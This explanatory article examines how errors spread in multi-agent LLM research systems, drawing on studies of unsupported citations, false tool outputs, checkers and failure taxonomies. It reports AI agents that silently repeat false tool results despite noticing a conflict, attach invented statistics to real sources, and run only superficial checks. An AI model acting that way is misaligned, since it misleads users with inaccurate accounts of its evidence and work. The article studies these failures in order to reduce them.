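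Many models detected the problem. For example, when Qwen3-235B in thinking mode accepted a false calculation, its reasoning mentioned a conflict 96.0% of the time and the correct number 64.2% of the time. Yet across the search and calculation tests, only 4.2% of the answers that repeated false tool output warned the user, or 1.5% excluding one model, Muse.

The two studies involve opposite mistakes, but in both, giving the user both values would have been more helpful. When tool outputs contradict each other, *AgentAbstain* (2026) passes an agent that tells the user the sources disagree and fails one that silently picks a source.

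### Citations that do not support the answer

Citing the statistics page makes the airport worker's error worse, because the page is a more authoritative source than the travel article. A user who clicks the link will find a working page on the right subject, but the total there is 41.2 million.

Research agents often cite pages that don't support their claims. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) checked the citations in reports from 14 models. For the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to relevant pages, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims that cited them.

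Support was lower when agents could search more. The researchers varied the maximum number of tool calls for two models and measured the share of cited claims that the source supported:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Onweller and colleagues think that models mix up facts as they combine more sources. But their scoring may exaggerate the problem, because they applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the passage, including any it was not meant to cover.

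Scores of this kind also depend on how much of the source the judge is given. An early version of *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026) reported that sources supported 40.2% of one system's cited claims and 18.9% of another's. A script had cut the second system's sources to 1,500 characters. After the researchers fixed the script, the second system had the higher rate of support. Onweller and colleagues cut pages to 5,000 characters before judging relevance, and if they did the same before judging support, they would have missed evidence further down the page.

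A claim that its citation doesn't support may still come from search results rather than the model's memory. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that the adjacent citation supported 30% to 46% of claims. Many of the other claims were based on search results that the agent had seen but not cited, and the rest may have come from memory. Invented links are a separate fault, and *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that they accounted for 3% to 13% of cited URLs.

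Teams add another place where citations can go wrong. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compared each agent's output with its own input in three open-source research systems. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in final reports began with the orchestrator. About 70% of the orchestrator's errors were citation errors: it had support for the claim in its context but used uncited text, left out the citation or gave an incomplete one. The rest were claims that its input did not support.

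The weakest of the three systems, TrajectoryKit, ran on the small model gpt-oss-20b. Its orchestrator repeatedly attached an invented statistic to a real source that didn't contain it. This resembles the airport error much more than a missing citation does, because a true claim with no link wastes the user's time but doesn't mislead them.

### Asking for doubt, evidence and quotations

Sun and colleagues tried the cheapest remedy, a short addition to each agent's instructions. It told the agent to consider whether the evidence could support another conclusion, name any conflict, and state remaining doubt in the final answer. The agent still had to give an answer. These are the results on MoNaCo's conflict questions for four of the five configurations:

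| Configuration | Accuracy, before and after | Escalate, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 30.1 → 23.2 | 1.6% → 60.7% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3 → 3.7 | 13.9% → 60.8% |
| Qwen-Agent, Qwen3.5-9B | 26.9 → 25.9 | 16.7% → 44.9% |
| Nemotron-Orchestrator-8B | 30.2 → 11.1 | 38.8% → 38.8% |

GPT-5 could express doubt when asked, so inability does not explain its earlier silence. It is less certain that the instruction reduced accuracy, because the researchers did not test whether the falls were larger than chance would produce. On GAIA, GPT-5's accuracy rose slightly, from 51.0% to 53.1%, while its Escalate rate rose from zero to 17.4%. The instruction didn't work everywhere, and on BrowseComp, Claude Code's Escalate rate rose from 0.0% to only 3.9%.

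A high Escalate rate may also be less useful than it looks. The measure ignores correct answers, so an agent that attached a warning to every answer would score 100%, even though an orchestrator could learn nothing from its warnings. A fair test would also count how often the agent doubts correct answers.

Yang and colleagues achieved modest gains by telling six models to check conflicting tool outputs with further calls. The models repeated false search results in 70.0% of cases, down from 75.4%, and false calculations in 30.4%, down from 40.2%. Accuracy hardly changed when the outputs were correct. Telling the models to compare outputs with memory reduced the repetition of false search results further, to 67.6%, but accuracy with correct results fell from 94.2% to 90.9%.

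In Xiao and Yu's test, telling models to search for evidence against the leading answer raised Qwen3-Next's accuracy by 23.0 points and GLM-5's by 30.1. MiniMax M2.5 opened more contrary evidence when given this instruction, but its accuracy fell by 10.5 points. The instruction can bring a document into the context, but the model still has to draw the right conclusion from it.

The report format could include an explicit option for workers to state an unresolved conflict, with a place for each value and its source. Sun and colleagues recommend giving agents such an option in the harness so that a conflict noticed early isn't lost by the end, but they did not test it. A worker could use the option when the airport's website gives 41.2 million and its annual report gives 40.8 million. The orchestrator can then send a worker to check the aviation authority's figures or tell the user about both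 values. A worker shouldn't use the option just because an old memory disagrees with the official table.

Requiring quotations would also expose the airport worker's error. If the worker had to quote the 2025 total from the page it cited, its report would contain both "41,200" and 35.0 million, and the orchestrator could see that the numbers don't match.

Models don't always quote enough to support their claims. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), which concerns medical answers, Claude Opus 5's quotations fully supported only 37.1% of its claims. The share rose to 85.1% when another model added missing evidence from the sections that Opus 5 had read. A strict rule that accepts only claims fully supported by their quotations would therefore reject many claims that have good support. Stricter instructions can also cause models that check citations to raise more false alarms. In *Is this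 Citation on Point?* (2026), telling GPT-4.1 to look for the quoted words and for specific support raised the share of difficult bad citations it caught in legal briefs from 51.5% to 87.0%, but its false alarms rose from 16.1% to 30.8%.

The sources' original wording can also help the orchestrator. When Hirsch and colleagues gave AI-Q's orchestrator extracts from the sources in place of its workers' notes, the share of claims with supporting citations rose from 64.5% to 69.7%. A one-sentence instruction not to use uncited information did about as well, at 69.6%. Both gains are uncertain because the standard errors were three to four points. Neither change noticeably affected report quality.

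A number is easier to check than most claims, so quotations should work well for the airport's totals. But if the worker cites the old travel article instead of the statistics page, its quotation will match 35.0 million exactly and the check will miss the error. The complete airport brief also requires the row heading, which gives the year. This guards against the error unless the worker invents a heading that the article lacks.

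## How one error spreads and why checks miss it

Suppose the airport worker again reports the outdated 35.0 million passengers for 2025, this time quoting the old travel article, and the orchestrator concludes that traffic fell by 11.4%. If the user asked only for the change, the error spreads no further. But suppose the user also asked for the reasons and a forecast for 2026.

The orchestrator then writes a second brief: "Find out why traffic at Airport X fell by 11.4% in 2025." The worker has little reason to doubt the fall, because the brief presents it as a fact. It searches for bad news, finds an article about a two-week strike, and reports the strike as the cause. A third worker forecasts a recovery for 2026 because the strike is over. The final answer is coherent even though all of it depends on one outdated number.

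The error becomes harder to notice with each handoff. The first report gives the 35.0 million figure with a source that the orchestrator could open. In the second brief, the figure has become a percentage that appears on no web page. The strike then seems to confirm the fall, although the worker looked for a cause only because the orchestrator asked for one in the brief. If the orchestrator reviews the work at the end, it sees three reports that agree.

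### Eight steps at 95%

Small error rates matter when every step has to be right. If a task has *n* steps, each is right with probability *p*, and errors occur independently, the whole task succeeds with probability:

$$P = p^n$$

Eight steps that are each 95% reliable succeed together only 66% of the time, because 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66.

Now suppose that a check follows each step and that it catches and repairs 60% of the errors. The error rate per step falls from 5% to 2%:

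$$0.05 \times (1 - 0.6) = 0.02 \qquad 0.98^8 \approx 0.85$$

Even this imperfect check cuts failures by more than half, from 34% to 15%. But if it also spoils 1% of the correct values, success drops from 85% to 79%, because most of the values it checks are correct and even rare false alarms add up.

The formula also assumes that every error makes the final answer wrong, but some errors don't. When the worker lost the words "in thousands", for example, the missing factor of 1,000 cancelled out and the airport's percentage was still right.

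### Errors with a common cause

A bigger problem is assuming that agents' errors are independent. Agents in a team often share a model, a web page or a false statement in a brief, so one cause can produce several errors.

If shared causes of failure affect only the steps, the formula may be too pessimistic. In the extreme case, all eight steps fail together in 5% of runs and never fail otherwise, so 95% of runs succeed.

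An estimate that assumes independent errors is too optimistic when a check shares causes of error with the work it checks or with another check. Two independent checks that each catch 60% of errors together catch 84%, which raises success from 85% with one check to 94%. If the second check misses exactly the errors that the first missed, success stays at 85%. A developer therefore needs to know which errors each check misses, as well as how many.

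In *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, Krishnamaneni and Kurni (2026) calculated how a shared failure affects nine workers who vote on a yes-or-no question. If each worker is wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is wrong only 1.96% of the time. They then added a 10% chance of a shared failure, such as all nine workers reading the same misleading source, that makes each worker wrong 80% of the time. The majority's error rate rose to 11.57%.

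A verifier that is wrong 2% of the time, even during a shared failure, would lower the error rate to 2% if it decided every case. If the shared failure always misleads the verifier too, the error rate is 11.80%, slightly worse than with no verifier.

Agreement can be a warning sign. When workers are wrong 90% of the time during a shared failure, 24.28% of unanimous votes are wrong, compared with 11.75% of all votes. An orchestrator that investigates only disagreements would miss these unanimous errors.

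Those figures follow from assumed error rates, but experiments with real models point the same way. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) put factual errors into six kinds of team that answered questions requiring several Wikipedia articles. They used three Qwen models. Average accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, when the error was in the input all the agents shared, but by about 2 to 4 points when only one agent received it.

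Shared errors can be expected to do more harm because they reach more agents, and probably also because no agent has a correct copy for comparison. The orchestrator creates the same situation if it repeats an incorrect figure, such as "traffic fell by 11.4%", in every brief.

### Faults injected into a chain of calculations

Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *OrchestraBench*, tested which faults a model can recover from. Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked through a chain of calculations in which each stage used the previous result. The researchers changed the prompts to simulate five kinds of fault, with 30 runs for each, and checked the final number. They also presented the same calculations as a loan application that passes through four roles, and repeated the original test with other models. These are the shares of runs that ended with the right number:

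| Fault | Sonnet 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6, loan version | Opus 4.8 | Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool failure | 100% | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| Ambiguous delegation | 30% | 40% | 10% | 20% |
| Polluted context | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Conflicting outputs from agents | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Premature action | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When the tool failed, the model did the calculation itself. When the instruction was ambiguous, Sonnet sometimes inferred the intended operation. Sonnet never recovered from the other three faults, which Chen and colleagues call latent, and the wrong value passed through every later stage.

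Retrying did not repair the latent faults, so the model repeated the same error and detection took longer. Orchestrators that resend the same task, as GPT-5 often did in *Lost in Delegation*, would have this problem whenever the fault lies in the brief or the page converter.

For all faults except tool failures, an error at the start corrupted an average of 0.93 later stages in a three-stage chain and 4.67 in a seven-stage chain. Much of this increase is built into the test, because each stage has to use the number it receives.

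This is a small, artificial test. One model played every stage, so there were no real handoffs, and all three models are versions of Claude. With 30 runs per fault, the differences on ambiguous delegation are too uncertain to rank the models. The chain also contains few clues that a number is wrong, whereas a real worker might notice that 41,200 passengers is too few for a large airport. The zeros are therefore poor estimates of failure rates in practice. The contrast between visible and hidden faults is more credible because it matches the earlier tests in which models handled error messages well but accepted bad data marked "ok".

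### Central and independent teams

An orchestrator might stop some errors by comparing its workers' reports. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared five structures across 260 combinations of model, task and structure. In the centralised teams, an orchestrator reviews the workers' outputs before combining them. In the independent teams, the workers cannot communicate, and the last step joins their outputs without comparing them. In the decentralised teams, the workers debate one another. The hybrid teams have an orchestrator and some direct contact between workers.

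| Structure | Average success | Error amplification in traces |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 5.1 |

The figure of 17.2 is easy to misread. It doesn't mean that independent teams gave 17 times as many wrong answers. Kim and colleagues analysed the tokens in the traces to estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused. To compare failed tasks, they divided the team's failure rate by the single agent's:

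$$A_{\text{task}} = \frac{E_{\text{team}}}{E_{\text{single}}}$$

They put this ratio at about 1.1 to 1.3. The average success rates in the table give 63.0 / 53.4 = 1.18 for independent teams and 53.7 / 53.4 = 1.01 for centralised ones. On average, teams with an orchestrator avoided the extra failures of independent teams but did no better than a single agent. The trace measure had no significant effect on performance once the researchers accounted for other features of the teams, such as efficiency.

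Centralised teams avoided some types of error better than others. Agents failed to use previously established information in 24.1% of cases in independent teams and 8.3% in centralised ones. Numerical errors that build up through rounding or unit conversion fell less, from 23.2% to 18.3%. An orchestrator can notice that one report lacks something another contains, but a wrong number may look as plausible as the right one.

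Structure may not explain all of these differences. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, warn that comparisons of teams often confuse better coordination with access to more information. Kim and colleagues matched the tools and total reasoning tokens across teams, but centralised teams took 27.7 turns on average, while independent ones took 11.4. The independent teams were also a worst case, because nothing in them compared the workers' results.

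### Superficial tests

Many teams have an agent that checks the work, but it may check the wrong things. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), the source of the MAST classification of failures described in the next section, found that many of these agents made only superficial checks, such as whether code compiled or still contained "TODO" comments, even when their prompts asked for thorough ones. ChatDev, a team of agents that imitates a software company, produced an unusable chess program that passed this kind of review because no agent had tested it against the rules of chess.

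A superficial check on the airport report might confirm only that it contains two totals, a quotation and a working link, so the report with the 35.0 million figure would pass.

Cemri and colleagues then modified ChatDev to add a check against the task's high-level goal. They report that this raised success on 32 programming tasks by 15.6 percentage points, from 25.0% (8 tasks) to 40.6% (13 tasks).

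The better check may not explain all of the improvement, because the revised version also gave the agents more chances to fix mistakes. They kept reworking the program until the agent playing the chief technology officer confirmed that it satisfied every review, or until they reached a limit. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems on which ChatDev already scored 89.6%, the revised version scored only 91.5%.

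Adding a checking agent also gave mixed results in a team that solved maths problems. With GPT-4, a new arrangement with a separate verifier raised accuracy from 84.75% to 85.50%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With GPT-4o, it raised accuracy from 84.25% to 88.83%, but a clearer prompt that asked for verification reached 89.00% without the new agent. Before adding an agent, a developer should therefore try asking the existing ones to make a specific check.

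### A checker that sees only the report

A checker that sees only the report can confirm that a drop from 39.5 to 35.0 is 11.4%, but not that 35.0 was correct.

OrchestraBench tests this limitation directly. Chen and colleagues injected a latent fault or an ambiguous instruction at one stage, then let a model detect and correct errors there. When they also gave the model the correct value from the previous stage, 67% of runs recovered. Without that value, only 8% did, about the same as with no correction step. The model could repair the chain but needed something reliable to compare with the faulty value.

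An orchestrator rarely has a guaranteed correct value, so it has to get its evidence from a source. Besides the link in the report, the checker needs the user's question and the original brief, which specify the year and the kind of source, because the link may lead to the old travel article.

### A checker with the same memory

A model that has the right source may still judge a claim by what it remembers. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judging Against the Reference*. They gave 13 models factual questions, each with a reference answer and a candidate answer, and asked whether the candidate matched the reference.

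The researchers then replaced the correct reference with a wrong one, either a plausible answer or a random one of the same type. For a question about the best goalkeeper, for example, they replaced Gianluigi Buffon with Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper, or with Joyce John II, who was not a footballer. The judges still had to grade by the reference they received, which half of the candidate answers matched.

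These are some judges' accuracies on SciQ, a set of science questions that produced especially large drops:

| Judge | Correct reference → random replacement | Correct reference → plausible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% → 49.8% | 99.1% → 77.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% → 36.2% | 92.0% → 78.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6% → 49.3% | 91.7% → 72.6% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking mode | 99.0% → 85.2% | 99.2% → 95.7% |
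| GPT-5 | 97.6% → 95.3% | 99.4% → 98.1% |

The most common failure was rejecting a candidate answer that matched the incorrect reference. A judge that rejected every candidate would score 50%. Llama scored 36.2%, so it must also have accepted answers that contradicted the reference.

Poor understanding of the task doesn't explain these errors, because a judge's accuracy was almost the same with the original reference as with a replacement that matched the judge's own answer. Judges also followed the reference more often on facts that change quickly, probably because their memory of those facts is weaker. This is encouraging for passenger totals, but it conflicts with the earlier finding that models are hardest to correct on changeable facts.

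Prompting helped only partly. With random replacements, firmer instructions reduced GPT-4o's drop on SciQ from 48.7 to 34.1 points, but asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66.2 points, apparently because the reasoning gave it more opportunity to argue from memory. With plausible replacements, asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the drop from 22.0 to 17.8 points.

The experiment uses deliberately false references, so the drops are much larger than a team should expect when checking claims against accurate pages. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four question sets, which suggests that strong models mostly follow the references they are given.

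Lee and colleagues didn't test a judge that learned its facts from the same training as the agent it checks, which is the usual situation when an orchestrator and its workers run on one model. If both learned the figure of 35.0 million from that training, their agreement adds no evidence that the figure is correct.

Asking the same checker several times may not help much either. *VStress* (2026) reports a simulation in which a checker was wrong 35% of the time. When the errors were independent, taking the majority of five checks raised balanced accuracy (the average of the checker's accuracy on good answers and on bad ones) from 66.1% to 77.1%. When the checks shared a cause of error in their prompt, balanced accuracy reached only 71.2%. In the worst case, it fell to 64.9%.

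A checker that runs on the same model as the worker can still be useful if it works under different conditions. *VeriHarness* (2026) lists possible advantages such as concentrating on one claim, comparing answers from several attempts, and looking up evidence that the worker missed.

In the airport example, the orchestrator could start a new worker with an empty context and ask it for the 2025 total from the airport's statistics page, without mentioning the 35.0 million. Software can then compare the two figures and stop the run if they differ. This check is best done before the orchestrator asks why traffic fell, when there is only one number to correct.

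## Classifying failures from traces

When a team of agents gives wrong answers in a fifth of its runs, the developer has to decide what to repair. The errors might come from poor briefs, a page converter that loses table headers, or workers that answer from memory, and each cause needs a different fix. To count how often each one occurs, the developer needs a taxonomy, which is a list of defined failure types, and a reliable way to apply it to traces.

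### From reading traces to counting labels

Cemri and colleagues built MAST, a taxonomy of failures in teams of agents, from about 150 traces of five systems. Six experts read the traces, which averaged more than 15,000 lines. Starting without a list of expected failures, they wrote a short label for each problem they saw, compared labels across traces, merged those that described the same behaviour, and stopped when further traces produced no new types. Each expert spent more than 20 hours on this.

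The researchers then tested whether different readers understood the definitions in the same way. Three annotators independently labelled five traces, discussed their disagreements, and rewrote, merged or removed definitions. After three such rounds, their agreement reached 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, which measures how much more often annotators agree than they would by chance, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance level:

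$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the share of decisions on which the annotators agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Correcting for chance matters because most failure types are absent from most traces, so two careless annotators who nearly always answered "absent" would agree most of the time.

Labelling the full collection of 1,642 traces by hand would have taken too long, so OpenAI's o1 model did it, using the definitions and some examples that people had labelled. In a test against human labels, o1 made the same decision 94% of the time, with a kappa of 0.77. Together, these figures imply that chance alone would produce about 74% agreement:

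$$\frac{0.94 - 0.74}{1 - 0.74} \approx 0.77$$

Without the examples, o1 still matched people on 89% of decisions, but kappa fell to 0.58. Even with the examples, it missed 23% of the failures that people had marked, and people had not marked about 17% of the failures it reported.

The 0.88 figure comes from only a few traces, and the annotators had spent about ten hours settling their disagreements. A newcomer with only the written definitions might do worse. When the researchers applied the definitions to two systems they hadn't used to develop them, Magentic-One and OpenManus, agreement between people was 0.79.

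A taxonomy can also start from theory. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) derives the seven categories of its HORIZON taxonomy from published reports of agent failures and an engineering method for listing the ways a product can fail. The paper applies the taxonomy to single agents running on GPT-5 variants and Claude models. On 40 traces, agreement on the labels (kappa) was 0.61 between people and 0.84 between people and the model labeling the traces. The second figure can be higher if, for example, people reconcile their labels before those labels are compared with the model's.

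### The 14 modes of MAST

MAST sorts its 14 failure modes into three groups. These are the frequencies from the October 2025 version:

| Group | Mode | What happens | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design | Step repetition | An agent repeats work that the team has finished | 15.7% |
| System design | Unaware of termination conditions | Agents don't recognise when to stop | 12.4% |
| System design | Disobey task specification | The team breaks a requirement of the task | 11.8% |
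| System design | Loss of conversation history | An agent loses recent messages and returns to an earlier state | 2.8% |
| System design | Disobey role specification | An agent acts outside its assigned role | 1.5% |
| Coordination | Reasoning–action mismatch | An agent's action contradicts its own reasoning | 13.2% |
| Coordination | Task derailment | The team drifts away from the task | 7.4% |
| Coordination | Failure to ask for clarification | An agent goes ahead with unclear or incomplete information | 6.8% |
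| Coordination | Conversation reset | A conversation restarts and may lose progress | 2.2% |
| Coordination | Ignored input | An agent disregards what another agent told it | 1.9% |
| Coordination | Information withholding | An agent doesn't share something that another needs | 0.85% |
| Verification | Incorrect verification | Agents check something important inadequately | 9.1% |
| Verification | No or incomplete verification | Agents skip all or part of the check | 8.2% |
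| Verification | Premature termination | The team stops before it has finished | 6.2% |

The percentages must be shares of all the labels, because they add up to 100% even though one trace can contain several modes. Cemri and colleagues describe them as the prevalence of each mode in the 1,642 traces, but the share of traces that contain a given mode can be much higher. Step repetition, for instance, occurred in 327 (82%) of 400 traces from teams running on two open models, but made up only 17% of the labels.

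The seven systems ran mainly on GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have since replaced. Half the traces come from programming tasks. Only 195 come from GAIA, the benchmark most like the airport task, and Magentic-One produced all of them. A browsing team in late 2026 could have a very different mix of failures.

The mix of failures also depends on how developers organise a team. MetaGPT and ChatDev both imitate a software company. When both ran on GPT-4o and did the same programming tasks, MetaGPT had 60% to 68% fewer system design and coordination failures than ChatDev, but about 1.56 times as many verification failures. ChatDev has separate phases for review and testing, which may explain why it had fewer verification failures.

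MAST has no separate failure mode for misreading a tool's output or for letting memory override evidence. Cemri and colleagues focused on failures that better team design could reduce, and they acknowledged that others, such as hallucination, may come from the model itself.

An annotator still has to assign such errors to a category. In one example, a maths problem states that Scarlett bought 20 fish but does not give their price. The agent entered 20 as the cost of the fish in dollars and calculated a total of $43. The failure is labelled "no or incomplete verification", which is accurate because no agent checked the total. But a developer who saw only the label might add a checking agent, even though the original mistake was misreading a number.

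The low figure for information withholding also needs to be read carefully, because it may be an undercount. Cemri and colleagues illustrate this mode with an agent that managed a phone app and didn't tell its supervisor the required username format, so the supervisor's logins kept failing. Such omissions can be common. In 23% of the AppSci-Bench builds with attachments, orchestrators failed to pass on a field name they had. But an omission leaves no text in the trace to mark, so an annotator of the phone app trace may label the repeated logins instead.

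### Errors in using tools and evidence

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) covers tool failures in much more detail than MAST. Its taxonomy has about 20 categories, including two that MAST lacks. A tool-related hallucination is a made-up tool output or capability, such as the sales total of 191.34 that Granite 4 Small produced from its own test numbers. A tool output misinterpretation occurs when an agent makes unfounded assumptions about an output or uses it in the wrong context. Server errors, timeouts and missing pages also have their own categories.

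Four annotators with experience in software engineering and debugging marked 841 errors in 148 traces, an average of 5.7 per trace. For each error, they recorded the step, category, evidence and likely impact. Most traces came from an orchestrator and a search agent, both running on o3-mini, that answered GAIA questions together. The rest came from a single programming agent, which the researchers gave extra constraints to provoke errors.

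Formatting errors and failures to follow instructions made up 42% of all errors, but the annotators rated about 44% of these as low impact. Failed calls to outside services were much rarer but often harder to recover from, so a developer who fixed only the most frequent category might barely improve the answers.

The annotators judged each trace only by its contents. They could therefore catch a worker that mistook the airport's international figure for the total if the tool output included the column headings. If the converter had removed the headings, they would have had no original page to check the output against.

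*TRAIL* also tested whether models could do the annotators' job. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of eight models from early 2025, identified both the right category and the right step for 18% of errors in the GAIA traces and 5% in the programming traces, or 11% overall. In the GAIA traces, it did better at parts of the job, finding the right step for 55% of errors and reaching an F1 score of 0.67 for misinterpreted tool outputs. The programming traces were too long for three of the eight models to process.

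These scores can't be compared directly with o1's 94% on MAST because the tasks differ. For MAST, a model only has to decide whether each failure mode occurs somewhere in the trace, and it gets credit for each mode it correctly marks absent. TRAIL also requires it to find the step where each error occurs.

A more recent and much larger count comes from October 2026. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, analysed 3,211 failed runs in which groups of three to seven agents typically debated a question for up to five rounds. Their taxonomy, AgentInteractError, has six broad groups. The group for tools and evidence applied to 1,430 runs, or 44.5%:

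| Failure | Failed runs | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Agents didn't find the evidence, or matched it to the wrong person, thing or question | 715 | 22.3% |
| Agents relied on weak, fabricated or unsupported evidence | 567 | 17.7% |
| Agents ignored a tool result or other evidence, or didn't share it | 300 | 9.3% |
| Agents misread a tool result or other evidence | 14 | 0.4% |

A run can appear in several rows, so the rows add up to more than 1,430. The last row doesn't show that misreading is rare in browsing teams. A worker that found the right table but used the wrong airport's entry might be counted in the first row, as having matched the evidence wrongly. The agents also spent most of their effort deliberating, and Pitre and colleagues warn that the runs don't fully represent tool-heavy tasks like those in GAIA.

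These counts cover only failed runs, so by themselves they can't show which errors cause failure. For comparison, the researchers had a model label 500 successful debates without telling it the outcome. It found at least one error in 91.2% of them. Tool and evidence errors occurred in 39% of the successes and 38% of comparable failures. The biggest difference was how often agents stuck to a wrong interpretation after a correction, which occurred in 8% of successes and 60% of failures. The labelling method differed between the two groups, so the researchers interpret only large gaps.

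Teams can recover from many evidence errors, but they fail far more often without any evidence. Giving the agents access to retrieved text cut the failure rate on two sets of multi-step questions from 74.6% to 36.4%.

MAST's labels also appear in successful runs. Incorrect verification occurred in 20% of ChatDev's successful runs and 25% of its failed ones. Cemri and colleagues call some other modes more "fatal" because they appeared only in failed runs, but the reported percentages are consistent with a sample of only 30 runs per system. Information withholding, one of the modes they name, probably occurred in one failed run of each system.

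### When a model writes the categories

Magentic-One's developers automated almost the whole process. GPT-4o turned each log into a postmortem that gave the root cause and any contributing factors, then wrote its own short labels, or codes, for the postmortem. It sorted similar codes into groups and merged them, repeating this until the list settled or reached a limit on attempts. The developers drew up the list from 200 randomly chosen logs and then applied it to all of them. These were the three most common codes:

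- **Persistent inefficient actions:** agents keep doing something that has already failed, such as running the same search without changing the query.
- **Insufficient verification steps:** the team marks a task as complete without properly checking the data.
- **Inefficient navigation attempts:** agents misinterpret a page's layout and click through the wrong tabs or menus.

This procedure requires little human labour, but all the codes depend on the postmortem. If GPT-4o didn't notice that a worker had copied the wrong column, no later step could add a code for it. Repeated searches are much easier to spot in a log than one plausible but wrong number. People also don't label the same logs, so the method produces no agreement figure like MAST's 0.77. One of the ten final codes is "successful task completions", which a person compiling a list of failures would probably have removed.

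Pitre and colleagues chose the six broad groups themselves, then had the small model GPT-5.4-nano summarise each failed run and suggest three to eight labels, with evidence for each. Software merged duplicate labels and clustered those that fitted no existing category, and another model reviewed the clusters as possible new categories. The researchers also removed redundant categories by hand.

To test the result, three people described what went wrong in each of 200 failed runs before they saw the taxonomy. Of the errors they described, 93.4% fitted one of its detailed labels. This is a stronger test of coverage than asking people to choose from a list, because the list can't influence what they notice. The summaries also seem important, because models gave unreliable results when the researchers asked them to label whole transcripts directly, especially for the detailed labels.

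They also measured how many failed runs a researcher would need to read to find every type of failure. A random sample of 50 runs covered all the broad categories, and 200 runs contained about 92% of the 26 detailed labels. Finding 99% took 2,000 runs, and misread tool output was among the last types to appear. A taxonomy built from 150 traces, such as MAST, may therefore miss rare but important failures.

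### Labelling the airport failures

Consider three failed runs of the airport task. In the first, the orchestrator leaves the word "total" out of its brief, and the worker reports international traffic for both years. In the second, the brief is complete and the table has all its headings, but the worker copies the international column by mistake. In the third, the worker opens the right page and reports 35.0 million for 2025 from memory. Applying the published definitions gives these labels:

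| Taxonomy | Brief omits "total" | Worker copies the wrong column | Worker reports its memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAST | Information withholding | No exact match; nearest is no or incomplete verification | No exact match; perhaps reasoning–action mismatch |
| TRAIL | Task orchestration error | Tool output misinterpretation | Language-only hallucination |
| AgentInteractError | Poor information sharing | Tool or evidence output misread | Tool or evidence result ignored |
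| HORIZON | Instruction | No exact match; nearest is false assumption | False assumption |
| Magentic-One's codes | Ineffective team communication | Insufficient verification steps | Insufficient verification steps |

The first two runs end with the same wrong answer, a rise of 5.4%. A developer needs the trace to tell them apart and a taxonomy detailed enough to record the difference. Magentic-One's codes distinguish a bad brief from a misread table or a remembered figure, but they group the last two, even though those failures need different fixes.

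Several of these labels are debatable. For the first run, an annotator using MAST could instead blame the worker for failing to ask for clarification. For the third, reasoning–action mismatch fits only if the worker accepted 41.2 million in its reasoning before it reported 35.0 million. If the trace contains no such reasoning, the annotator may use a verification label instead.

The remembered figure is also hard to classify under TRAIL. Deshpande and colleagues illustrate language-only hallucination with a model that stated the wind speed in Paris without looking it up, whereas the airport worker looked up the figure and then disregarded it. "Context handling failure", which includes forgetting important context, would also be defensible. A developer who wants to know how often workers rely on memory over the evidence they retrieved should add a category for it.

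None of the five has an obvious label for a converter that strips the headings from a table. An annotator would probably blame the worker, and the developer might overlook the converter.

### Why the frequencies can't be compared

Percentages from different taxonomies can't be compared directly when one is a share of labels and the other is a share of failed runs. Information withholding makes up 0.85% of the labels in MAST. In AgentInteractError, poor information sharing, which has a very similar definition, affected 29 of the 3,211 failed runs, or 0.90%. But those 3,211 runs received 15,087 labels in all, so poor information sharing accounts for only 0.2% of the labels, less than a quarter of MAST's share. Similarly, AgentInteractError's whole group for tools and evidence covers 44.5% of failed runs but only 11.3% of labels.

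The figures would not be directly comparable even if they were all converted to the same unit. MAST's collection includes successful runs, whereas the 3,211 runs all failed. The tasks, team designs and underlying models also differ, and any of these can change how often a failure occurs.

A category's share of errors also depends on which other categories the taxonomy includes. If annotators found 42 misread tool outputs among TRAIL's 841 errors, those would make up 5.0% of the total. Without categories for formatting errors and failures to follow instructions, the total would fall by 353, and the same 42 errors would make up 8.6% even though the agents' behaviour had not changed.

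Studies also measure agreement between annotators in different ways. Pitre and colleagues report agreement of 0.73 between people on their detailed labels. This is a Jaccard score, the number of labels that annotators share divided by the number that any of them chose. It excludes agreement that a failure is absent and doesn't correct for chance, so comparing it with MAST's kappa of 0.88 can't show which study's annotators were more consistent.

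Comparisons are more reliable when a developer applies one taxonomy to the same team before and after a change, with the same tasks and annotator. Cemri and colleagues did this when they revised ChatDev and a maths team, so they could see which failures had become less common as well as whether accuracy had risen. Labelling with o1 cost only $1.80 per trace on average.

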